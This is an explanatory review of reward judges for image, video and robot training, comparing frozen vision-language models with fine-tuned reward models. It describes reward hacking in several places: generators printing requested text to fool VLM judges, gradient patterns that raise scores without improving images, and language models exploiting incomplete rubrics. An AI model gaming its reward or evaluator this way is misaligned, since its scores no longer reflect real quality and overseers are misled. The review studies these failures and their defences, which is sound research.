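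On this benchmark, asking about several dimensions gave no advantage over one broad question when the judge only had to answer "yes" or "no". The single question "Does this video match the prompt?" gave 53.70, slightly above the 53.30 from all three groups of questions without explanations. It was also above the 52.15 from several detailed match questions with explanations, so the number of questions doesn't explain the improvement.

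These scores also don't show how long each judge remained stable, because the paper gives one result for each combination instead of a training curve. Three groups of bare yes-or-no answers might have remained stable for longer than the single broad question without reaching a higher peak score.

Some of the published averages do not match their area scores. The five area scores for visual quality and physics average 52.4, not the reported 53.20. Those for answers without explanations average 52.9, not 53.30. Four of these five are identical to the scores for match and physics, which suggests a copying error. If the area scores are right, neither run did better than the original generator. The five scores for all three groups with explanations do average the reported 55.38, so the main result is unaffected.

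### Explanations and real clips work together

The researchers tested all four combinations to separate the effects of the explanations and the real clips, using the same three groups of questions each time. They then repeated the experiment with 5,000 clips from another collection, VideoUFO.

| Real clip shown to the judge | Explanation in the target answer | OpenVid-1M | VideoUFO |
|---|---|---|---|
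| no | no | 53.02 | 53.10 |
| no | yes | 53.15 | 53.22 |
| yes | no | 53.30 | 53.54 |
| yes | yes | 55.38 | 55.15 |

Without real clips, explanations added only 0.13 points on the original collection. With real clips, they added 2.08. The difference between these gains is the interaction:

(55.38 − 53.30) − (53.15 − 53.02) = 1.95

On VideoUFO the same calculation gives 1.49. Repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.26. If every combination varies by that amount, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 0.52, so both results are well beyond run-to-run variation. By contrast, using the full set of questions and explanations without real clips gives a score that can't be distinguished from the original generator's 52.99.

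The content of the explanations matters more than their length. In one run, the researchers replaced each question's explanation with one from another video, matched by question group and yes-or-no answer. The score fell to 52.47, below the 53.30 for answers alone. Putting the explanation before the answer made no measurable difference. Longer explanations of over 100 words reached 54.85 at step 2,000 but dropped to 51.89 by step 3,000. The researchers suggest that many of the extra words had little to do with the video and diluted the useful part of the gradient.

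The real clip also has to match the caption. With clips from other captions, the score was 53.06, about the same as with no clips.

According to *Diffusion-DRF*, the real clip calibrates the judgment and the explanation turns it into a detailed gradient. That fits the results, but the reward could also partly measure resemblance to real footage. The VLM wrote the explanations for physics and visual quality about the real clip, so a generated clip that resembles it may make those explanations more likely. Simple imitation is unlikely, however, because fine-tuning the generator directly on the same real videos gave only 53.42, and the full method increased the diversity of the generated videos.

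The experiments therefore don't show that several dimensions are enough to make a frozen VLM a good judge. The gain in peak quality depends on paired real footage, which a dedicated reward model could also use. In the RewardDance experiments, for example, a reference image improved a fine-tuned judge more than replacing its regression head did.

### Which parts of the video does the gradient change?

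The clearest evidence that the dimensions complement each other comes from a test that added blur, noise or a brief freeze to part of a clip. If the gradient were spread evenly, the damaged part's share of the gradient divided by its share of the video would be 1. This ratio was 2.5 for the full method and 1.3 for answers without explanations.

A second test used 200 clips whose captions said nothing about the background. It compared defects in things that the caption mentioned with defects in the unmentioned background:

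| Target answers | Mentioned in the caption | Unmentioned background |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 2.34 | 1.05 |
| Physics | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Visual quality | 2.12 | 2.15 |
| Answers without explanations | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| All three, with explanations | 2.52 | 2.23 |

The match questions detected almost no defects in the background. If the caption is "a cat is walking", a generator trained only on the match questions could distort the wall behind the cat without losing reward. The questions about physics and visual quality detected these defects.

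However, a well-placed gradient isn't enough to improve the generator. The visual-quality questions located both kinds of defect well, yet training on them alone lowered the overall score. The test also used defects that the researchers had added, so it doesn't show whether the judge would detect the subtler changes that a generator produces when optimised against it.

### Why several scores can be harder to exploit

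An exploit that raises one score may leave the others unchanged or lower them. How much this helps depends on how the developers combine the scores. In this invented example, the prompt is again "four apples", and the judge gives each image three scores:

| Image | Match | Plausibility | Quality | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four apples | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three apples and a "4" floating in the air | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
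| Three apples in a style that raises every score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The floating numeral wrongly raises only the match score. If match were the whole reward, the image would score 0.20 above the correct one. With the mean of three scores, it is only 0.02 above. With the minimum, it is 0.20 below, because the numeral lowers its plausibility score.

Small differences in reward still matter under strong optimisation. In the idealised formula with a KL penalty, training multiplies the ratio of faulty to correct images by exp(difference in reward / β). At β = 0.05, the numeral becomes about 55 times more common relative to correct images under the match score alone. Under the mean, it becomes 1.5 times more common, so the mean slows this exploit but doesn't stop it. Under the minimum, it becomes 55 times rarer.

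Both rules fail on the image in the last row. Suppose the VLM tends to answer "yes" to almost any question about a glossy, brightly lit picture. This raises all three scores, so the faulty image outscores the correct one by 0.13 under the mean and by 0.10 under the minimum. This is a real risk when one VLM answers every question, because all the answers depend on the same image encoder and the same tendency to approve.

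The benefit of extra scores depends on how independent their errors are. If each of three judges wrongly approves 10% of faulty images and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1% of them. If the same flaw causes all their errors, the figure stays at 10%. Reinforcement learning can find even rare failures, but only among the images the generator produces, so making such failures rarer should at least delay over-optimisation.

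The minimum also has a drawback, because one mistaken "no" can take away most of the reward from a correct image, and the risk grows with the number of questions. The judges described here use less strict rules. *Diffusion-DRF* averages the log-probabilities of the target tokens, which penalises a very unlikely token more heavily than an ordinary average of probabilities would. Giving equal weight to each question or each dimension instead of each token left its result almost unchanged, at 55.31 and 55.45. The paper doesn't test a minimum.

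### Dedicated reward models with several dimensions

Developers can also fine-tune a judge to score several dimensions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, broke down human judgment into 61 yes-or-no questions about images and 64 about videos. Trained annotators provided about 5 million answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a VLM, CogVLM2, to reproduce them. The reward is a weighted sum:

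R = Σ wᵢ × (1 if the answer to question i is "yes", otherwise 0)

They learned the weights from pairs of images or videos that people had compared. On pairs of six-second videos, the result agreed with people 72.1% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 62.5% for the best other judge they tested.

A video can have a higher total score and still be worse on one dimension. Xu and colleagues used their judge to choose pairs of better and worse videos, then trained a generator on those fixed pairs, a method known as direct preference optimisation (DPO). When they chose pairs by total score, the preferred video was worse on at least one dimension in 28% of pairs. They then tried keeping only pairs in which the preferred video was at least as good on every dimension.

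| Method of choosing pairs | Match to the prompt | Amount of movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.733 | 0.053 | 4.303 |
| Higher total | 1.697 | 0.034 | 4.515 |
| At least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 4.573 |

Choosing pairs by total score raised the total but made the videos match their prompts less well. The stricter rule avoided that loss and gave an even higher total. Movement scores still fell, but by less, even though the rule excluded every pair in which the preferred video scored lower on movement. The same judge chose the pairs and gave these scores, so they show how the rule changed the balance between dimensions but not whether the generator exploited a flaw in the judge.

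VideoAlign also has several dimensions, and Liu and colleagues averaged its scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. To keep one score from influencing another, they had the model compute the two quality scores at points in its input before the prompt appears. The model processes its input from left to right, so the same video gets the same quality scores whatever the prompt.

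With an averaged reward, the generator could still get worse on one dimension. In one training run, VideoAlign scored the new model's videos above the original model's 88% of the time for visual quality and 91% for motion, but only 28% for match. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. In a run with the same averaged reward but a different KL penalty, the figures were 91% for visual quality, 81% for motion and 68% for match. Both runs used the same judge and dimensions, so the training method determined whether the generator raised its average score while getting worse on match.

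This complicates the main comparison in *Diffusion-DRF*, which describes VideoAlign as a scalar reward but doesn't specify how it combined the three scores. If it used their average, both judges assessed several dimensions and training optimised a single number in each case.

A weighted sum of answers to yes-or-no questions, like VisionReward's, doesn't require fine-tuning either. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen VLM's probability of answering "yes" to each criterion. A VLM proposed the criteria by explaining why people had preferred one image to another, and a regression on those preferences weighted the criteria and discarded the least useful ones. This needed only 256 pairs of images. Human preferences can therefore shape which dimensions count while the VLM stays frozen.

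### Decomposed questions for images

AlphaGRPO applied the same general idea to still images, with Qwen3-VL-30B as a frozen judge. A language model first breaks the prompt into questions about what the image should show, including objects, attributes, positions, counts and actions. It then writes questions about quality, such as whether an animal has plausible anatomy or whether lettering is legible. Where it can, it replaces an abstract property with something visible, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes a question about steam rising from the cup. A prompt can produce several dozen questions, and Huang and colleagues dropped prompts with more than 50.

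The judge gives each question a probability of "yes". If s is the average for content and q is the average for quality, the reward is their geometric mean:

reward = √(s × q)

This penalises an imbalance between s and q. An image with s = 1.00 and q = 0.36 gets 0.60, while an ordinary average would give it 0.68. But s and q are themselves ordinary averages of the scores in their groups, so failing one of 20 content questions lowers s by at most 0.05.

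Removing the quality questions lowered the score on short TIIF-Bench instructions from 78.7 to 76.3, which is no better than the 76.4 before training. The GenEval score hardly changed, at 87.4 with the questions and 87.3 without. TIIF-Bench mainly tests whether images follow instructions, so the quality questions seem to have helped the generator follow instructions too.

Separate questions were also better than combined ones. When Huang and colleagues merged the full list into at most ten questions for each prompt, the results on TIIF-Bench stayed about the same, but GenEval fell:

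| Questions for each prompt | GenEval | Positions | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| At most ten, merged | 81.1 | 63.0 | 71.8 |
| All | 85.0 | 74.3 | 82.5 |

A question that combines several requirements can still get a fairly confident "yes" when one of them fails. After training with the merged questions, the generator was worse at positions and counting than before.

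In a comparison on 200 prompts from real users, people preferred the trained generator's images 40.5% of the time and the original's 30.5%. The judge chose the trained generator's images more often than people did (51.3%, against 34.7% for the original), mostly because it rated fewer pairs as equal. Leaving out ties, the trained generator won 57% of comparisons according to people and 60% according to the judge, so the judge overstated the improvement only slightly after this fairly short training run.

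Asking the judge many questions isn't always necessary. With the same training algorithm, training on the likelihood of the prompt did about as well on GenEval as training on AlphaGRPO's questions. That likelihood is a single number, but Huang and colleagues compute it from every token of the prompt, so it responds to many separate details. The number of separate scores is therefore a poor measure of how much information the judge's feedback contains.

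### Rubrics for images

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, asked o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to write ten criteria for each prompt and then mark every image as passing or failing each one. The reward is the share of criteria that the image passes. They trained several generators on this reward and on others, using the same training framework for each generator. These are the GenEval scores for three of them:

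| Reward | Judge | Phi-3 generator | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 76.2 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| CLIP similarity | frozen | 80.9 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| HPSv2 | fine-tuned | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| UnifiedReward | fine-tuned | 80.0 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Ten-item rubric | frozen | 84.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

The rubric gave the best result every time, but its judge, o4-mini, is also a much stronger model than the others, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ten criteria and how much from the judge. CLIP similarity, a single number from an older frozen model, beat both fine-tuned judges on all three generators. GenEval tests objects, counts and positions, while HPSv2 and UnifiedReward were trained on human preferences, so the benchmark suits some rewards better than others.

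People checked 1,000 criteria, found 98.1% consistent with the prompt, and agreed with o4-mini's marks 94.8% of the time. At that rate, if the errors were independent, about 41% of images would have at least one wrong mark out of ten. Scoring each image by its lowest mark would therefore be very noisy, and averaging the marks makes more sense. The check didn't cover whether the rubric had left out anything important.

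Training on the rubric didn't improve counting in a small generator built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Its GenEval counting score was 25.0 before training and 24.7 after. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the judge, o4-mini, which miscounted objects in poor images where bicycles or zebras overlapped. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge could still pick out better images from the original generator. When Feng and colleagues generated eight images for each prompt and kept the four that scored highest under the same reward, the counting score rose to 37.5.

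### When the policy exploits the rubric

The clearest reports of policies gaming rubrics come from research on language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as satisfied from a rubric that omits something important. A stronger judge can make fewer marking errors, but it will still apply an incomplete rubric as written.

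*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one such case. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual accuracy. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should include, so the model learned to include more of them and got worse on qualities the rubric barely covered.

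Rubrics also don't remove the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and reliably reproduced reward hacking in the models trained against them. This is the same kind of shared blind spot as in the apple example, but here the cause is known. The risk may be greater when one call to the judge marks every criterion, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), since the same reading of the answer then determines all the marks. *Rubric Dropout* detects exploitation by having a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers, then measuring how many criteria only the training judge accepts. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

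Image rubrics have a similar bias towards things that should be present, because a prompt describes what a picture should contain and rarely what it should leave out. In one example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added an unrequested person, and the image still scored highly. Their generator trained on weighted criteria did not add the person. But a checklist made only from the prompt might also have missed the person, because questions about the hat and the snowball don't mention people. The match template in *Diffusion-DRF* explicitly accepts additions that don't contradict the caption. The judge would need a question about unrequested text to catch a painted "4" reliably.

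## Which weaknesses do image generators find in each kind of judge?

Generators trained on dedicated reward models often learn a particular look, such as very bright colours, and keep producing broken objects that the reward models don't penalise. The best-documented exploit of a frozen VLM is to write the requested answer in the picture. With either kind of judge, a generator that can follow the judge's gradient may learn small pixel changes that raise the score without improving the image, though the clearest evidence for this comes from a dedicated reward model.

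### Distorted objects that score well

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, on several rewards in separate runs. One was HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences, and another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, which they call ORM, is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also combined HPSv2 with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and they evaluated the images with other scorers throughout.

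Each run mostly improved the reward it was trained on and closely related scores. Training on HPSv2 raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered prompt-matching scores, and the metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM improved prompt matching but lowered preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains.

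The pictures showed the same trade-offs. Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours, and training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. *The Image as Its Own Reward* similarly reports that training on PickScore tends to reduce image quality and that training on a reward for legible lettering slightly harms aesthetics.

Every reward also left distorted objects in the images. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and one human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether the scorers penalised such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one faulty image for the same prompt. In this selection from their results, a tie counts as half a correct answer:

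| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, a small model trained on people's ratings, scored the faulty image higher more often than the clean one. The detector and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, but when their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three quarters of the time. A racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket, so training on either reward would do little to correct the frame.

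This looks more like a failure to penalise distortion than a reward for it, but that failure is enough to cause harm if a change that raises the score also distorts the object. The training runs used only dedicated reward models and a detector, so they don't show whether a frozen VLM would have the same weakness.

### Turning a frozen VLM into an artefact detector

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as the remedy, and it is the most accurate scorer on these pairs. It is the artefact detector mentioned earlier, a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an automatically rewritten prompt.

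The rewriting starts from a simple question about whether the image has unrealistic artefacts. The VLM answers it for a set of labelled images, and the procedure collects the ones it gets wrong. A language model then examines samples of these errors, suggests what is wrong with the question and rewrites it. Each new version gets a score based on the labels:

score = y · log P(yes) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(yes))

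Here y is 1 for a faulty image and 0 for a clean one, and P(yes) is the VLM's probability that the image has artefacts. For a faulty image, raising P(yes) from 0.4 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.92 to −0.22. The procedure keeps the best versions of the prompt and repeats the cycle. One resulting prompt contains a question about irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

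During training, the reward is the rescaled probability of "no". The paper doesn't report the original question's accuracy, so the benefit of rewriting it is unclear. It also doesn't say whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so the 80% may be too high.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards. These are the realism scores that GPT-4o gave the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

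| Main reward | 1B generator, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B generator, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward increased realism every time. With HPSv2, it also lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller generator. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. On LLM4LLM, a benchmark with two fine-tuned judges, most gains were smaller. The perception score of the 7-billion-parameter generator fell from 0.462 to 0.456 when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the combined reward.

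The table also complicates the account of hacking, because all the original rewards made the smaller generator more realistic, even though they left many distortions in place. Only the larger generator lost realism, with HPSv2 and with the detector. It started out more realistic, so its realism had more room to fall.

These results show that a frozen VLM can supply information missing from a dedicated reward model. They don't show how long a generator could be optimised against ArtifactReward before exploiting it, because ArtifactReward was always used alongside another reward. If it were the only reward, a generator could probably score well with a nearly empty scene, which has few places for an artefact to appear.

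### Writing the answer in the picture

The LLaVA counting exploit shows that a frozen judge can fail even when the generator has no access to its gradient. Black and colleagues asked LLaVA what was happening in each image, then used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare its description with the prompt. The score was the reward. The generator only had to make the requested number appear in the description, because LLaVA was never asked directly about the number.

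Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and the picture shows eight. If LLaVA correctly describes eight turtles, its description matches the prompt less well and the reward is lower. If the picture also has lettering that resembles "six turtles", LLaVA may repeat those words, which raises the reward. The generator learned to produce such lettering from scores alone, so hiding the judge's gradient did not prevent the exploit. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

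Using LLaVA's descriptions to calculate the reward also changed the style of the images. On prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the generator followed the prompt much more closely, but nearly all its images became more like cartoons or other artwork. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may usually appear as drawings in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. The second explanation would also fit the simple scenes that Hong and colleagues saw with the detector and ORM, because a reward that depends on recognising the content gives easily recognised pictures an advantage over more natural ones.

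Black and colleagues report on their project page that, with enough training, the generator destroyed all meaningful image content on every objective they tried. These included file size, which a computer can measure exactly, so even an accurate reward can ruin the images if it leaves out most of what people want.

The same paper includes a smaller test with a trained reward model, ImageReward. A separate aesthetic score declined for only one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park". The decline began within 25,000 reward queries and wasn't severe. The judges, prompts and measurements differ too much between the tests to say whether LLaVA or ImageReward resisted over-optimisation for longer.

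### Do newer VLMs still respond to written text?

LLaVA was an early VLM, so later models might not share its weakness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* with 500 images from the generator DALL-E 3. They altered many of the instructions before generating the images, so the images matched the original instructions to varying degrees. They edited the images in several ways and asked eight VLMs to score the match before and after the edits.

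Printing the whole instruction on the image raised the average score for every VLM and every kind of scene. The table gives the results for four of the judges:

| Judge | Indoor scenes, original | Indoor scenes, with instruction printed | Increase across five kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 2.30 | 39% to 110% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.64 | 8% to 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.17 | 6% to 13% |
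| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 4% to 7% |

Lettering affected GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B much less than LLaVA-1.5, but it did affect both. GRPO compares images made for the same prompt, so even a small, consistent bonus for lettering would favour images that have it over otherwise equal ones.

When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes, the effect of the printed instruction fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%. When they asked it to reason before scoring, the effect was 6.0%. Switching to paired comparisons did not remove the weakness either, because printed instructions and other edits also influenced choices between two images.

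Other edits had less consistent effects. Drawing boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 but slightly lowered Qwen's, so a generator that learned to draw boxes for one judge might gain nothing from another. Brightening images and adding black borders also often raised scores, but the evidence for these smaller effects is weaker. The paper counts an edit as successful if the average score rises at all, which would happen about half the time by chance. GPT-4o-mini's average rose in 65% of cases.

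Misleading text in images also fools vision-language models on tasks other than image scoring. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that it reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26% on a benchmark called SCAM. The paper also describes SceneTAP, a system that has misled leading VLMs by placing misleading words where they look natural in the scene, so text doesn't have to look like an obvious caption to influence a judge. Researchers were still working on defences in August 2026, when *QuISE* (2026) proposed one.

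In these tests, people or software added the text on purpose, but during reinforcement learning the generator has to produce the lettering itself before training can reinforce it. Modern generators may do this more easily than the one Black and colleagues used, which could produce only garbled words. Before its PromptEcho training, Z-Image scored 93.2 out of 100 for written text on the short prompts in TIIF-Bench.

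Even so, Liu and colleagues' training with a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge raised Z-Image's counting score on GenEval from 0.75 to 0.85 and QwenImage-2512's from 0.56 to 0.68. GenEval's detector wouldn't have counted painted numerals as objects, so both generators really did get better at showing the right number of objects, at least for the length of training used.

Developers can also penalise unrequested text. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with several VLM rewards, one of which lowers the score for any visible text when the prompt is labelled as incompatible with lettering. That rule would cover a painted "4" in a picture of apples. Another reward penalises plastic-looking textures, repeated small patterns, incoherent details and implausibly even lighting, which overlap with the faults ArtifactReward targets. The developers specially trained these judges, but a frozen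 VLM could answer similar questions.

### Why access to the gradient matters

When a generator learns only from scores, it has to produce an exploit by chance before training can make it more common. The judge's gradient removes much of the need for luck. If x is the image and δ is a small change to it, the new reward is approximately

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the effect on the reward of slightly changing pixel value i.

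A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 such values. Suppose that every gᵢ is either +0.0001 or −0.0001 and that each value changes by 1/255 of its full range, too little for most people to see. If each change follows the sign of its gradient, the effects add up and the reward rises by about 0.31. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel and the reward typically changes by only 0.0003. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers use the same principle to make a model mislabel a picture through tiny changes that leave it looking the same to a person.

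Training a generator is more constrained than attacking one picture because the generator uses the same weights for all its images and can't freely adjust each pixel. It is more likely to learn patterns that raise the score across many prompts, and these may be visible. In the *Diffusion-DRF* experiments, PickScore and VideoAlign caused unrequested styles and distortions that were easy to see. An invisible pattern would damage the images less, but it would raise the reward without improving them.

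### Flattening the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack that exploits places where the score changes sharply. It measures this sharpness as

sharpness = average of [r(x) − lowest r(x + ε)], with ε no larger than ρ

This is the most the score can fall when someone makes a small change to the image, no larger than ρ.

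To test whether sharper rewards are less reliable, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using gradients from HPSv2. They tracked the reward's sharpness along with scores from PickScore and ImageReward, which stood in for people's preferences. As sharpness increased, both scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because many things change together during training and something other than sharpness could have caused the decline.

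The proposed solution is to replace the reward with its lowest value nearby:

flattened r(x) = lowest r(x′), for images x′ within distance ρ of x

Suppose one picture scores 0.95, but a tiny change can reduce its score to 0.60. Another scores 0.85, and no tiny change reduces its score below 0.80. The first picture has the higher ordinary reward, but the second has the higher flattened reward. For small changes, the flattened reward is roughly r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the original score minus a penalty for a steep gradient.

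Searching all the nearby images would take too long, so the method changes the image and the generator's weights by one small step each, in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It then calculates the training gradient with both changes in place and applies the update to the generator's original weights, leaving the reward model unchanged.

The researchers added this to several methods that train a generator on the reward's gradient. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two of them, AlignProp and ReFL, on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark:

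| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

Without flattening, AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of reward hacking. With flattening, all three scores rose. ReFL showed no such decline, but flattening still improved its results.

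The large rise in HPSv2.1 under AlignProp is surprising if flattening only prevents exploitation, because removing false ways to gain reward should normally make the score harder to raise. Flattening may also make the optimisation itself work better, so not all of the gains can count as evidence of less hacking.

The evaluation also relies heavily on other preference models, which may have the same weaknesses as HPSv2. ImageReward, for example, scored the faulty image higher in 62 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues collected. A study with 17 people gives some independent support. Participants preferred the images from flattened training about 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% for the match to the prompt, across two larger generators and two training methods. The researchers consider this study too small for firm conclusions.

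### Is a frozen VLM safer against gradients?

The sharpness experiments trained only on HPSv2, so they don't compare it with a frozen VLM. A judge with frozen weights still has a gradient, and that gradient can still be unreliable. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training on the gradients of either frozen judge eventually became unstable.

The judge with many questions may have resisted over-optimisation for longer partly because its reward covered many words. A pattern that makes "Yes" more likely won't necessarily do the same for a 50-word explanation of a particular scene. This benefit would come from the readout, so a fine-tuned VLM that kept its text output could have it too.

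Many of the good results for frozen judges come from methods that use only their scores. PromptEcho, for example, never passes the gradient of Qwen3-VL to the generator, so its success provides little evidence about gradient-based training. There is also no obvious reason why ordinary pretraining would make a VLM resistant to adversarial changes. Image classifiers usually need special training on such changes, which takes a lot of compute. For now, the good results for frozen VLMs seem to reflect less testing against gradients rather than greater safety.

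Researchers could help settle the question by measuring the sharpness of one VLM before and after fine-tuning. Doubling every score also doubles the measured sharpness, so they would first need to put the two sets of scores on the same scale, for example by dividing by the spread of scores on a fixed set of ordinary images. They could also train a generator on a flattened reward from the frozen VLM, since this requires only the VLM's gradient and no changes to its weights.

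## Does the comparison come out differently for robots?

Fine-tuning has brought clearer benefits for robots than for image generators. In experiments from early 2026, judges trained on robot data usually scored attempts more accurately than general VLMs of the same size, and often worked better as rewards. Newer general VLMs have since matched or overtaken these specialised judges at scoring recorded attempts. But accuracy on recordings can be a poor predictor of what a robot will learn. In *CRITICHACK*, robots trained against specialised judges opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

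### From CLIP similarity to trained judges

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early methods, which relied on general pretrained models. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP without further training and rewarded a policy for reaching states whose images matched a description of the task. RL-VLM-F (2024) instead had a VLM compare pairs of images and trained a reward model on its answers. The VLM stayed frozen, but the robot learned from the trained reward model. The summarising model learned in much the same way when Lee and colleagues distilled PaLM 2 XS's choices.

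Two later methods use a frozen VLM directly. GVL gives the VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each, so that it can't infer progress from a frame's position. TOPReward gives the VLM the whole video and uses the probability that it outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether the robot completed the task.

A model that judges a robot's attempts can score whether the robot completed the task or how much progress it made. A completion reward gives a policy nothing to learn from until it succeeds, whereas a progress reward also distinguishes between failures. In simulated tests for *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on a learned model's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure score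 did much worse.

### Does training on robot data make a better judge?

Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations, so they give a model few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing these videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure under "place the pepper on the shelf" and a complete failure under "clean the pot". They also created failures by cutting successful videos short. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on these examples and some natural failures to score each attempt from 1 to 5.

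The table shows the average error in that score on their benchmark, RoboRewardBench. The last column covers only RoboArena, a collection of real attempts that people had graded:

| Judge | Trained to score robots | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | yes | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | no | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | yes | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | no | 0.892 | 0.847 |
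| Qwen3-VL 4B | no | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.227 on the whole benchmark but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. The rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and of failures created with the same relabelling and cutting used for the training data. The larger gain may partly reflect the model's familiarity with that procedure, although people checked every test label and the test tasks were new to the model.

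In another run, Lee and colleagues left the artificial failures out of the training data. The 4-billion-parameter model's error on the whole benchmark rose to 1.450, compared with 1.032 for the same VLM before fine-tuning, although its error on RoboArena was only 0.797. The model had probably learned to give high scores to anything resembling the demonstrations, which were all successes. Fine-tuning on the fuller dataset improved the same VLM, which suggests that the problem was the narrow training data rather than fine-tuning itself.

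Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied the rewards instead, success after training was 10% on the towel task and 45% on the drawer task. With human rewards, it was 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Google had also trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, so this experiment doesn't compare RoboReward with a general VLM that was not trained for robotics.

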